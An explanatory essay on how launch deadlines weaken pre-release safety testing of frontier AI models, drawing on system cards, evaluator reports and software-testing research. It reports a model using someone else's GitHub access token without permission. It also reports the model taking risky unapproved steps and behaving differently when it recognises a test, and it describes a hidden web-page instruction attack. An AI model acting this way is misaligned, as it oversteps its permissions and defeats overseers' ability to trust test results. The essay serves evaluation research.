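# How release deadlines affect safety testing of AI models before launch

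## How an AI model is tested before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies run such tests on their frontier models, the most capable of the day. They use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Developers do most of the testing themselves, and external evaluators, which are outside organisations given access to the model, do the rest. The best-known evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI models can do unaided; and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model covertly works against its developer.

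An external evaluator's testing window is the time between its first access to the model and the date its results are due. The window often falls shortly before release, when the company may already have set a launch date. The worry is that testers will miss problems they would otherwise have caught, or that the company will dismiss the ones they find.

### From training to the system card

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example. Anthropic has released stronger models since, but the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 names the people or team behind each step of the decision. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests, usually on release day.

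A model is first trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, the company shapes it into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people or other AI models rate highly. The company saves copies of the model during training, called snapshots, which can differ quite a bit even within the same training run. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better on weapons-related science and others on hacking or autonomous work. Its final assessment used the best score any snapshot had reached. Some of the snapshots were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want these because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do.

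Anthropic staff started using Opus 4.6 before its training was over. This is an example of internal deployment, in which a developer's own people and systems use a model, often well before any public release. Employees sent in hundreds of observations. In one case, the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, but had no credentials. It searched an internal system, found someone else's access token, and used it. Anthropic also had an older model check roughly a tenth of what Opus 4.6 did in everyday coding work.

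Internal use gives the company evidence from real work, which staged tests can only imitate, but it also lets the model act on company systems before much of the testing is done. Claude Mythos Preview was a considerably stronger model, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before opening it to wide internal use, the first time it had done so. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, more than a month before the system card came out in April. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

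In-house testing runs alongside this process, and external evaluators join towards the end. For Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot would sabotage AI safety research, and found no cases of this. Apollo Research received early snapshots on 24 and 26 January but gave no formal assessment, for reasons explained later.

The results then go to the company's decision-makers. At Anthropic, three teams (Bio, Cyber and a new team called Takeoff Intel) tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities and wrote a capability report, with Takeoff Intel handling the final version. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The report and the review went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy, and to the chief executive. These two decided which AI Safety Level the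 model required. Each level is a package of security measures and limits on use. They chose level 3, which was already in force for earlier models.

That choice took judgement. One threshold for level 4 was the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could rule this out by benchmark alone only if a model scored below certain cutoffs, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them, so Anthropic relied on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees who answered thought the model could do the job with tools that were available or coming soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

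Starting with Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped sorting models into safety levels in this way. Instead, its specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the company's existing risk assessment. OpenAI's process is broadly similar, and at both companies the people who make the final safety decision work for the company that wants to launch the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

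### What testers look for

Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out AI research on its own. Anthropic relied mostly on what it calls rule-out evaluations, which are tasks that a model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. A model that fails them probably lacks the ability. Passing a test means only that the test can no longer rule the ability out. By the time of Opus 4.6, this was true of most of the automated biology tests for the higher threshold.

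Anthropic therefore turned to slower methods. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group the model's help, withhold it from another, and compare their work. In one such trial on creative biology, the assisted group did about twice as well as the control group, though the experts who read the plans did not broadly rate any of them as highly creative or likely to succeed. In expert red teaming, specialists test by hand whether the model gives dangerous help.

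Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it could do. They cover whether it deceives users, goes along with misuse, or takes drastic steps that nobody approved. Much of this testing is now automated. For each model, Anthropic ran about 2,400 staged investigations in which one AI model probed another, and then had a model grade the transcripts.

The remaining tests check the safeguards, such as refusals and filters, that are meant to prevent harmful results. In one common attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping that a model reading the page will obey them. A developer can measure how often such attacks succeed with and without its extra filters.

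The list of areas tested before release has grown over time. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers seven areas, including model welfare and general capabilities. Anthropic also uses external evaluators, under a framework it wrote partly to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, and considers their input when deciding whether to launch.

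### Why testing takes time, and why it comes late

A model's score depends heavily on how the testers set it up. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 55.1% for Opus 4.6 at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest. The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can make a much larger difference. On one automated test of AI research skill, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the standard scaffold's score.

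Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The evaluator runs the task, reads the failures, works out which come from the set-up and which from the model, changes the set-up, and runs the task again. There is no obvious point at which to stop, because a low score after two rounds might mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator has not yet found the right prompt. Evaluators do this because many users will try many approaches once the model is public, some of them cleverer than the evaluator's first attempt, and anyone who steals the model can retrain it.

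Testers would like to begin early, but the version that the company will release appears only near the end of training, and the model's behaviour can change until then. Anthropic saw early versions of Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian or Arabic. One early snapshot also cited instructions from a fictional food company in an old research scenario. The final model did this much less often, although Anthropic had done nothing specific to fix it.

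A developer has more time to test an early snapshot of a model than the final version, but the results may not apply to the model it releases. Anthropic ran its automated tests for weapons risks on several snapshots, including the final one, but ran red teaming and uplift trials on an earlier helpful-only version because they take longer. It then compared automated scores and concluded that the earlier version was about as capable in the ways that mattered. This approach is sensible, but it relies on the sort of automated test that Anthropic itself described as largely saturated, and two snapshots that both score near the top of an easy test may still differ on a hard one. The UK institute had the same problem with its early snapshot, and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

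Developers can also discover mistakes in their tests late in the process. Anthropic said it was well into its evaluation of Mythos Preview when it found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often saw only the final snapshot of a model, shortly before public release. A newer arrangement places them inside the company for months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as organisations that will work this way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as a team of six for four months, with a remit covering training through to internal deployment.

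### Weaker findings and weaker force

A fixed launch date could do damage in two separate ways. Testers might find fewer problems because they skip a round of elicitation, drop the human trial, or report finding no problem when another two weeks of testing would have revealed one. Their findings might also have less influence on the launch decision, so that the company releases the model despite a problem everyone has read about in the report.

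Test findings differ in how much they change the model, its safeguards or the decision to release it. Releasing a model despite a known problem or an unmet requirement is a waiver, even if nobody signs a form. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was too eager and took risky steps without asking, so it changed its coding product, Claude Code, to curb this. Prompting did not reduce the habit when the model operated a computer through its screen and mouse, and Anthropic released the model with a published warning that more work was needed.

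How a developer interprets a finding can also make it count for less. In one test for Mythos 5.1, a helpful-only version ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are fair, but they left a worrying score with little effect, and a reader of the card cannot tell whether Anthropic would have built a better test with more time.

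Failing to find a problem and failing to act on one need different remedies. Extra weeks of testing achieve nothing if the company disregards the results, and a strict rule about responding to problems doesn't help when nobody has found them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers both failures, warning that outside evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

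### Telling the deadline apart from other causes

If an evaluator reports limited findings a week before launch, the deadline is an obvious possible explanation, but there are others. The team may have been too small, the tests may have been poor, or the developer may have restricted what the evaluator could see. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved better than it would in real use.

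Ideally, a study of how testing time affects results would give the same evaluators the same model, tests and access, and vary only the time. If that isn't possible, evaluators could keep testing after launch and count the problems they find that were detectable beforehand. Comparing releases that had long and short testing windows can be misleading, because a company that expects problems may schedule more time. Longer windows would then coincide with more problems found, even if the extra days revealed none. Deadlines set for reasons unrelated to the product provide much better evidence.

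Adding testers can partly make up for a short testing period. If ten people can find in three days what one person would find in thirty, the constraint is staffing. But some work can't be divided this way. A trial with human participants has a set duration, and a round of elicitation can't start until the previous one ends.

A release deadline can limit the time for running existing tests or for developing new ones. Running a poor test for longer produces the same result. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so another week of running Cybench would have taught Anthropic nothing. Another few months might have let the company build a harder test.

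Limited access is a similar problem, because more time does not help an evaluator who cannot see the model's reasoning or try a version without refusals. Its effect is best judged by comparing evaluators who had equal time but unequal access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private contracts usually set the terms of access to non-public information, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting evaluation. The company that sets a short testing window may therefore also be the one that limits access, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate from outside.

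Test results are harder to interpret when a model can tell a test from real use, an ability Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it has spotted the test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when testers asked it to tell a real conversation from a staged one, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The low rate of mentions therefore doesn't prove that the model mistook the tests for real use.

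In Apollo's preliminary tests, Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a significant amount of time. It declined to give a verdict and said that its work should not count as evidence in either direction. It seems that the model's awareness undermined the existing tests and that there was too little time before the release to design better ones. Whether further experiments would have worked is unknown.

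A company may launch a model with a known problem because the date is close, because it honestly thinks the problem is minor, or because it would have launched in any case. To tell whether the deadline reduced the effect of a test finding, it would help to compare how the same company treated similar problems found months before launch and days before. It would also help to know whether the company wrote down its threshold before the results came in, and whether it relaxed that threshold afterwards. A fix soon after launch is suggestive, since it means the company took the problem seriously but still did not wait. Most of this evidence is in internal records, and Brundage and colleagues include governance records and staff interviews in the non-public material they want auditors to have.

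## What shorter testing does to a result

Shorter testing mainly weakens null results, in which testers looked for a problem and found none. The value of a null result depends almost entirely on how hard the testers searched. By contrast, if a tester gets a model to write out working instructions for a nerve agent, it hardly matters whether the search took an hour or a month. Null results are also the ones a company cites when it calls a model safe to release. Fairly simple mathematics shows how much shorter testing weakens these results, and when the effect is small.

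### The worth of a clean test

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a clean test by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be for a risky model and for an acceptable one. Let p_u be the share of trials in which a risky model does something harmful, and p_s the share for an acceptable model. A risky model gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p_u)^n. Dividing by the same expression for the acceptable model gives:

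Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the clean result was equally likely whether or not the model is safe, so it provides no evidence. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of safety.

Suppose a risky model does harm once in 1,000 trials and an acceptable one once in 2,000. If a model does no harm in 520 trials, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, that result is about 0.77 times as likely from the risky model as from the acceptable one. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the model was risky would now put it at 44%. With a fifth of the trials, the ratio is about 0.95, and the same person would put the chance at 49%.

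Suppose that exactly one trial produces a harmful output. With 520 trials, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, which moves even odds to a 61% chance that the model is risky. With 104 trials, it is 1.90, which moves them to 66%. The failure is slightly stronger evidence in the shorter test because one failure in 104 trials is a higher failure rate than one in 520. But the shorter test is less likely to reveal a failure at all, since the risky model would fail at least once in only 10% of the shorter tests, compared with 41% of the longer ones.

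The gap in strength between positive and negative results is even wider in tests for dangerous abilities. If testers can reproduce a harmful output, that nearly settles whether the model can produce one at all, provided their procedure rarely gives false alarms. Finding no harmful output is very little evidence that the model can't produce one, because testers may not have tried the prompt that works.

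How much evidence a shorter test loses also depends on how common the harm is. If a risky model fails once in 100 trials and an acceptable one once in 200, then 520 clean trials raise the odds that the model is acceptable about 14-fold, while 104 raise them only 1.7-fold. If the risky model fails once in 100,000 trials, even 520 clean trials provide almost no evidence, so cutting the test to 104 to meet a deadline loses very little. Kaur calculates that raising the odds tenfold would then take about 460,000 clean trials.

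How strong a clean result has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials if a risky model does the harm once in 100 trials, and about 92,000 if it does the harm once in 10,000.

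All of this assumes that the trials are independent, but AI test prompts usually aren't. Testers often write them from templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its paraphrases too. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction reduces the 520 prompts to the equivalent of roughly 150 independent ones, or about 29%. The ratio for a clean test then moves from 0.77 to about 0.93. A team in a hurry can easily generate more paraphrases, which raises the prompt count in the system card without adding much evidence. If the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, extra prompts may add no evidence.

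Testers can also save time by running each prompt only once or twice. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply with it on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates began near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. Failures occurred about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's answers.

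### Better tests or more trials

The same formula applies to any testing procedure if p_u and p_s are the chances that the procedure elicits harm from a risky model and from an acceptable one. Kaur imagines an expert red-team campaign that succeeds against risky models 90% of the time and against acceptable ones 10% of the time. If one such campaign finds no harm, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Reaching the same ratio with the benchmark for one-in-1,000 harm would take around 4,400 prompts.

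The 'usefulness of a testing campaign depends on the gap between its success rates against risky and acceptable models, so a high success rate is not enough by itself. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against risky models and 85% against acceptable ones barely separates the two, and five empty runs of it provide slightly less evidence than one empty run of the first kind. These percentages are illustrative, but the arithmetic holds for any procedure.

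An accurate test procedure takes time to build and more time to check. To find out whether it catches 90% of risky models, testers run it repeatedly on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and count how often it detects that ability. Kaur observes that AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate, and considers the rate for acceptable models even harder to estimate. An expert's campaign of a hundred prompts still counts as only one trial, because each prompt depends on what happened before. For a second trial, testers must begin again with a different operator or a fresh random start.

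Testers can also get more information from each prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, instead of noting only whether it did. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But their forecasts of the most dangerous query were too low about a third of the time, and the results could depend heavily on which queries were in the small set.

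*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, in which harmful outputs are common, and then reweights the results to estimate how often the original would produce them. This needs fewer samples, but someone must first build the unsafe version, which an evaluator who can only send the model prompts can't do.

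### How many problems a longer search would find

Software engineers have long used a model of defect discovery that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979. As Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set it out, the expected number of defects found by time t is:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of defects that unlimited testing would find, and b is the rate at which testers find each remaining defect. Testers find defects quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer remain. If b is 0.1 a day (an illustrative figure), they find 39% of the defects in 5 days and 86% in 20. They find nearly 10% on the first day but only about 1% on the twenty-first. Cutting a day from a long test therefore misses few defects, but a team that gets 5 days instead of 20 misses more than half of what it would have found.

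The curve depends on some strong assumptions. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), these include a constant detection rate for every fault and instant, perfect fixes. In *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, Huang and Lyu (2005) state that models of this family also assume that fixes introduce no new faults.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. A programmer can delete a faulty line, but a developer who wants to remove a bad behaviour from a model has to retrain it or put a filter around it. Either may reduce the behaviour without ending it, and retraining may create a new one. People also build new tools around a model after its release, which can bring out abilities that it didn't show in testing. So testers have no fixed set of defects to find, and a percentage of "defects found" has no clear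 meaning.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ohba, another software reliability researcher, observed an S-shaped curve in which discovery starts slowly, and attributed the shape to faults that depend on one another. The formula is m(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)]. With b again at 0.1, testers find only 9% of defects in 5 days and 59% in 20. Elicitation may follow this curve more closely, since evaluators spend the first days learning how to get a new model to work properly, though this is only an analogy. If it holds, very short testing windows are worse than the Goel-Okumoto curve suggests.

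Some flaws may also take a very long time to find. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the search for security flaws with a discovery rate that falls as a power law. In its scenarios, the crudest automated method stops finding flaws after a few months, while more creative methods are still finding them ten years later. If problems in AI models follow a similar pattern, a final week of testing that finds nothing new would be poor evidence that few problems remain.

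### The cheapest day to release

Goel and Okumoto also asked when a company should stop testing. Let c1 be the cost of fixing a defect before release, c2 the higher cost of fixing it afterwards, and c3 the cost of each day of testing, including any penalty for a late launch. If the product stays in use long enough for every defect to appear, releasing on day T costs in total:

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[a − m(T)] + c3·T

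One more day of testing costs c3. It also catches about ab·e^(−bT) defects before release, and saves c2 − c1 on each. Testing pays for itself until the daily saving falls to the daily cost. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the cheapest release date:

T* = (1/b) · ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

Suppose there are 100 defects, b is 0.1 a day, and an early fix costs 1 unit. A late fix costs 11 units in the first three rows below. Huang and Lyu cite earlier work that estimated late fixes cost about ten times as much as early ones.

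| Cost of waiting, per day | Extra cost of a defect after release | Cheapest release date | Defects left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Day 23 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | Day 16 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | Day 7 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | Day 46 | 1 |

The release date moves about a week earlier each time the cost of waiting doubles, and about a week later each time the extra cost after release doubles. If waiting costs 100 units a day or more in the first case, the cheapest policy is not to test.

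An AI developer directly bears the costs of waiting, including lost sales and ground lost to competitors, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If a company counts only its own repair costs, the first row of the table could apply to it and the last row to the public. Their preferred dates would then be 23 days apart, even though nobody had been careless or dishonest. The formula also assumes that a company can repair a problem after release at some price, which is reasonable for a filter that needs adjusting but not for an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help.

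Even for ordinary software, the formula is hard to apply while testing is still going on. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed a record of 397 faults and refitted the curve after each batch, as a real manager would have to. The formula first indicated release at 30,500 time units, but the cheapest release time was actually 79,397. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21% more than the minimum. Waiting until 51,000 would have cut the excess to within 0.3%, so most of the extra cost came from acting on the first signal to stop.

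### More machines instead of more days

A team short of time can sometimes compensate by using more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how far this works for fuzzing, a method that feeds a program automatically generated inputs until something breaks. They analysed runs on nearly 300 programs, treating twice the machines as twice the inputs per minute. Doubling the machines found the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time took many more machines, and each new bug might require another doubling. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes this pattern, reporting that well-coordinated machines sped up the search by more than their number would suggest.

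Either way, a team could fit 20 days of automated searching into 5 by using at most four times as many machines. This matters for AI because so much of the testing is automated. A short window need not reduce the number of benchmark prompts, so the fall from 520 trials to 104 may never happen. The same law also means that a longer window does little good if the evaluator just leaves the same automated search running, since each new bug takes exponentially more time to find.

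Extra machines help less with making a test more discriminating because, as with elicitation, each attempt builds on the last. Huang and Lyu include the cost of new testing tools when calculating the release date, and find that the tools are worthwhile if they are cheap enough or catch enough extra faults. A tool that takes three weeks to build won't be ready in a two-week testing window, but a developer could build it before the model exists and reuse it for later models, at least until they become too capable for it, as Opus 4.6 was for Cybench.

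### Shortcuts that nobody sees

Testers may also respond to a deadline by doing worse work without saying so. Robert Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) models why software developers do this. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts one of his examples, in which a team was running late with software for a new factory. The developers met their deadline by taking a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

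*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) models time pressure as a game between two developers who work for the same manager. Each has a probability p of getting a deadline that good work can't meet, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with an impossible deadline can admit it and finish late, or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice. A developer who finishes late while the other appears to be on time receives a career penalty, C. If only one takes a shortcut, both receive a smaller penalty, Q1, because poor software hurts the company's reputation. If both take shortcuts, each receives a penalty, Q2, that is between Q1 and C.

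If the other developer is honest, admitting a delay looks bad only when the other developer's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p. The expected loss from honesty is C(1 − p), and the loss from taking the shortcut is Q1, so honesty is the better choice once p exceeds 1 − Q1/C. If C is 4 and Q1 is 2, that threshold is one half. At p = 0.4, the expected loss from honesty is 2.4, compared with 2 for the shortcut, so both developers take shortcuts. At p = 0.6, the expected loss from honesty falls to 1.6, which is less than the loss from the shortcut.

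Austin finds, surprisingly, that very aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts, because there is little shame in missing a deadline when everyone misses them. Modest amounts of slack, however, don't always protect quality. The result depends on the developers trusting each other, because above the threshold it is still stable for both to take shortcuts. Austin assumes they will settle on the outcome that is better for both.

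Basten and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with students. In the first, 48 students chose between abstract options. They chose quality in 25% of the impossible cases when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and in 79% when 90% were. In the second, 124 students did small web-programming tasks, and the share rose only from about 43% to 60%. Neither experiment showed the sudden switch at one half that the model predicts, and the researchers concede that a workplace where 90% of deadlines are impossible may not function. Derek Jones, on the blog The Shape of Code, doubts that the model has any practical use, because nobody can estimate the penalties. He suggests regular code reviews to expose a lone shortcut.

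Shortcuts in safety testing can be hard to detect from a report. An evaluator who skips two rounds of elicitation and finds nothing can report the result in the same words as one who completed every round. A reviewer can check a positive finding by repeating it, but can check a null result only if the evaluator has described the procedure and published its success rate on a positive control.

The result about very tight deadlines is harder to apply. Teams that test the same model usually share a launch date, so if one team can't finish by then, several probably can't. A team should then lose little by admitting this, as long as it expects the others to do the same. But Austin's honest developer gets to finish the work late, while an evaluator who asks for more time may not get it. Apollo Research openly declined to give a verdict on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model without one.

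## Software engineering studies of time pressure and late defects

Software researchers have run experiments in which some testers get less time than others, and have studied how deadlines affect real projects. In most of the experiments, people under time pressure find more defects per hour. A single tester often finds fewer defects in total, but the loss tends to be much smaller than the cut in time, and researchers detected no loss in several experiments. Records of real projects are less encouraging, because people there can also skip checks and overrule objections.

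### Testers with less time

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, had 130 students at Aalto University in Finland look for defects in part of the text editor jEdit. The researchers had planted 24 defects there, and the program also contained some real ones. In the first year, 79 students tested it for two hours in a supervised classroom. The next year, 51 students took as long as they liked and reported their own hours, which averaged 9.87.

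Students given two hours found 7.58 defects on average, and students with no limit found 11.28. The first group therefore found two-thirds as many defects in a fifth of the time, or 3.79 an hour compared with 1.14. Testers find the easy defects first, as the Goel-Okumoto curve implies, so someone who stops after two hours will nearly always have a better hourly rate than someone who continues for ten. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that time pressure improved the students' attention. On average, 82% of a student's reports were valid in the two-hour group, compared with 73% in the group with no limit.

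The two groups came from different year classes and worked in different conditions, which makes the comparison less reliable. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) used a better design, in which most of the 54 students did the work once with time pressure and once without. They reviewed the written requirements for a cash machine and an online shop, listing defects and writing test cases. Nobody had a fixed time limit, but in the pressured sessions the researchers multiplied each student's points by a factor that fell from 1.8 at five minutes to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85 minutes.

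Students under time pressure found an average of 4.32 defects, compared with 4.77 for students without it, but they found more per hour (5.90 compared with 4.32). These averages imply that the students under pressure took roughly 45 minutes, while the others took a little over an hour. The two groups' test cases scored almost exactly the same.

The difference in defects found was not statistically significant, so this counts as one of the experiments that found no harm. But the confidence interval ran from a medium-sized loss to a small gain, and with only 97 observations, the researchers could easily have missed a loss that would matter in safety testing. Students who spent longer also tended to find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that time pressure reduces the number found only by leaving less time to look, not by making people worse at looking. If so, a release deadline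 that shortens safety testing would still leave evaluators finding fewer defects.

The experiment also counted defects without weighing their severity, so a tester who found five trivial defects would have scored better than one who found a single disastrous defect. The stakes were low too, because performance counted for a negligible part of the course grade.

Salman and Turhan (2018), in *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, found a clearer loss among 87 master's students at the University of Oulu. The students wrote test cases for MusicFone, an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. One group had 30 minutes and the other had 60. Participants in a pilot had needed about 45 minutes. The researchers measured coverage, the share of 68 possible test cases that each student wrote.

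In the first year, average coverage was 12.1% with 30 minutes and 13.8% with 60. In the second year, with new students, it was 11.4% and 14.9%. The effect of time pressure was statistically significant across the two years. But the hurried students did not rate their own performance significantly lower, so testers' self-ratings may be a poor measure of how much a deadline has hurt their work.

But doubling the time raised coverage by less than four percentage points, and even the students who had an hour missed about 85% of the possible tests. Their inexperience and the unfamiliar app probably mattered more than the time limit. Without the one-hour group for comparison, readers might have blamed the deadline for gaps that another half-hour would not have filled.

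The type of task may explain some of the differences between experiments. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that time pressure does the least harm when the goal is quantity, such as listing as many defects as possible, and more when people need one correct answer to a complex problem. In a ten-person programming experiment they cite, time pressure led to more errors. By this reasoning, a deadline should do less harm to running a list of known attacks against an AI model than to elicitation.

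Experience may also matter. In the 2014 experiment, students who had worked in the software industry found 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the other students found 4.1 under pressure and 5.1 without it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but Mäntylä and colleagues point to similar results among golfers and tax researchers. Professional evaluators might therefore cope with deadlines better than students. But Mäntylä and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 179 professional auditors worked more efficiently but less effectively under time pressure, so expertise doesn't reliably compensate for having less time.

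### Testing what the specification promises

Time pressure may also narrow what testers look for. Software testers tend to check that a program meets its specification and neglect to try things the specification doesn't cover. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The research survey *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in software already in use.

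The researchers in Oulu also used their MusicFone experiment to study this bias. They sorted the test cases from the first year into consistent ones, which checked behaviour stated in the specification, and inconsistent ones, which went beyond it. They then gave each student a score:

z = c/C − ic/IC

Here c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent test cases that the student wrote, and C and IC are the numbers possible, 18 and 50. A student who wrote 9 consistent and 5 inconsistent test cases would score 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. A score above zero means the student covered more of the expected behaviour than of the unexpected. Every student scored above zero, but time pressure made no significant difference to the scores, and the average was slightly higher in the group with more time.

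That result did not hold when the researchers repeated the experiment three times and combined the new results with the original (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023, *Confirmation bias and time pressure*). Overall, time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias, although the results varied between sites. The original experiment, with about 40 students, may have been too small to detect the effect. The same could be true of other experiments that found no harm from time pressure.

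Salman and colleagues suggest that testers under time pressure leave expected cases to automated tests and spend their own time on unexpected ones. Similar advice could apply to testing AI models. A team with a week to spare before launch can run its existing benchmarks, which cover known dangers. If the team is short of time, it will probably drop the open-ended exploration that might reveal new ones.

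### More people for a shorter time

Different testers find different defects, so several people working under a time limit can find more than one person without a limit. Mäntylä and Itkonen measured this by pooling the reports of randomly chosen students and counting each defect once. Five students with two hours each found 19.32 defects on average, compared with 11.28 for one student with no limit, who took about as long as the five combined.

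That comparison holds the total labour constant. But an evaluator usually has a fixed team, and the launch date determines how long the team can work. It is then more useful to compare teams of the same size, which Mäntylä and Itkonen's figures also allow:

| Testers | Defects found in two hours each | Defects found with no limit | Short test as a share of the long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.58 | 11.28 | 67% |
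| 5 | 19.32 | 25.41 | 76% |
| 10 | 25.77 | 32.52 | 79% |
| 40 | 40.87 | 44.39 | 92% |

A lone tester finds a third fewer defects when testing time falls from ten hours to two, while a team of forty finds only 8% fewer. If AI evaluation works the same way, short testing windows will hurt small external teams the most and might barely affect the largest teams.

Larger teams also produce more reports to sort through, and there may be little time for this near the end of a testing window. Excluding duplicates, only 69% of the combined findings of five testers working under time pressure were valid. The figure falls to 42% if duplicates are counted as invalid.

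Dividing the same number of hours between more people does not always find more defects. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite data on software inspection in which one person reading for four hours found 18% of the defects, while two people reading for two hours each found 16%. But across the studies they compared, adding a second person without cutting the time increased the number of defects found by about half, with gains ranging from 25% to 78%. In one of the experiments they cite, a single tester found 56.5% of the defects and two found 73%. It made little difference whether the two used the same technique, so most of the gain came from having another person.

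Someone could find any of these defects in a few hours, so the results may not apply to elicitation, in which each round depends on the last. Extra people will also help less if they all use the same prompts and software, because they will tend to miss the same things.

### Time pressure on real projects

Students in an experiment can't cancel a code review or hire contractors. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure to find out what happens when people have those options. Most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure.

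Time pressure seemed to be most common in quality assurance, presumably because testing comes late, when overruns in earlier work have already used up the time. It was usually caused by poor estimates of how long the project would take. Business reasons for an early release and unplanned change requests also contributed. Rearranging the stages of a project did not relieve the pressure if the final deadline stayed the same.

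One study in the review found that complex projects had smaller overruns when they still had money left after the first round of corrections. Projects that spent their whole budget on the original work had no money left to fix it. A developer that schedules AI testing right up to the launch date similarly leaves no time to fix the problems it finds.

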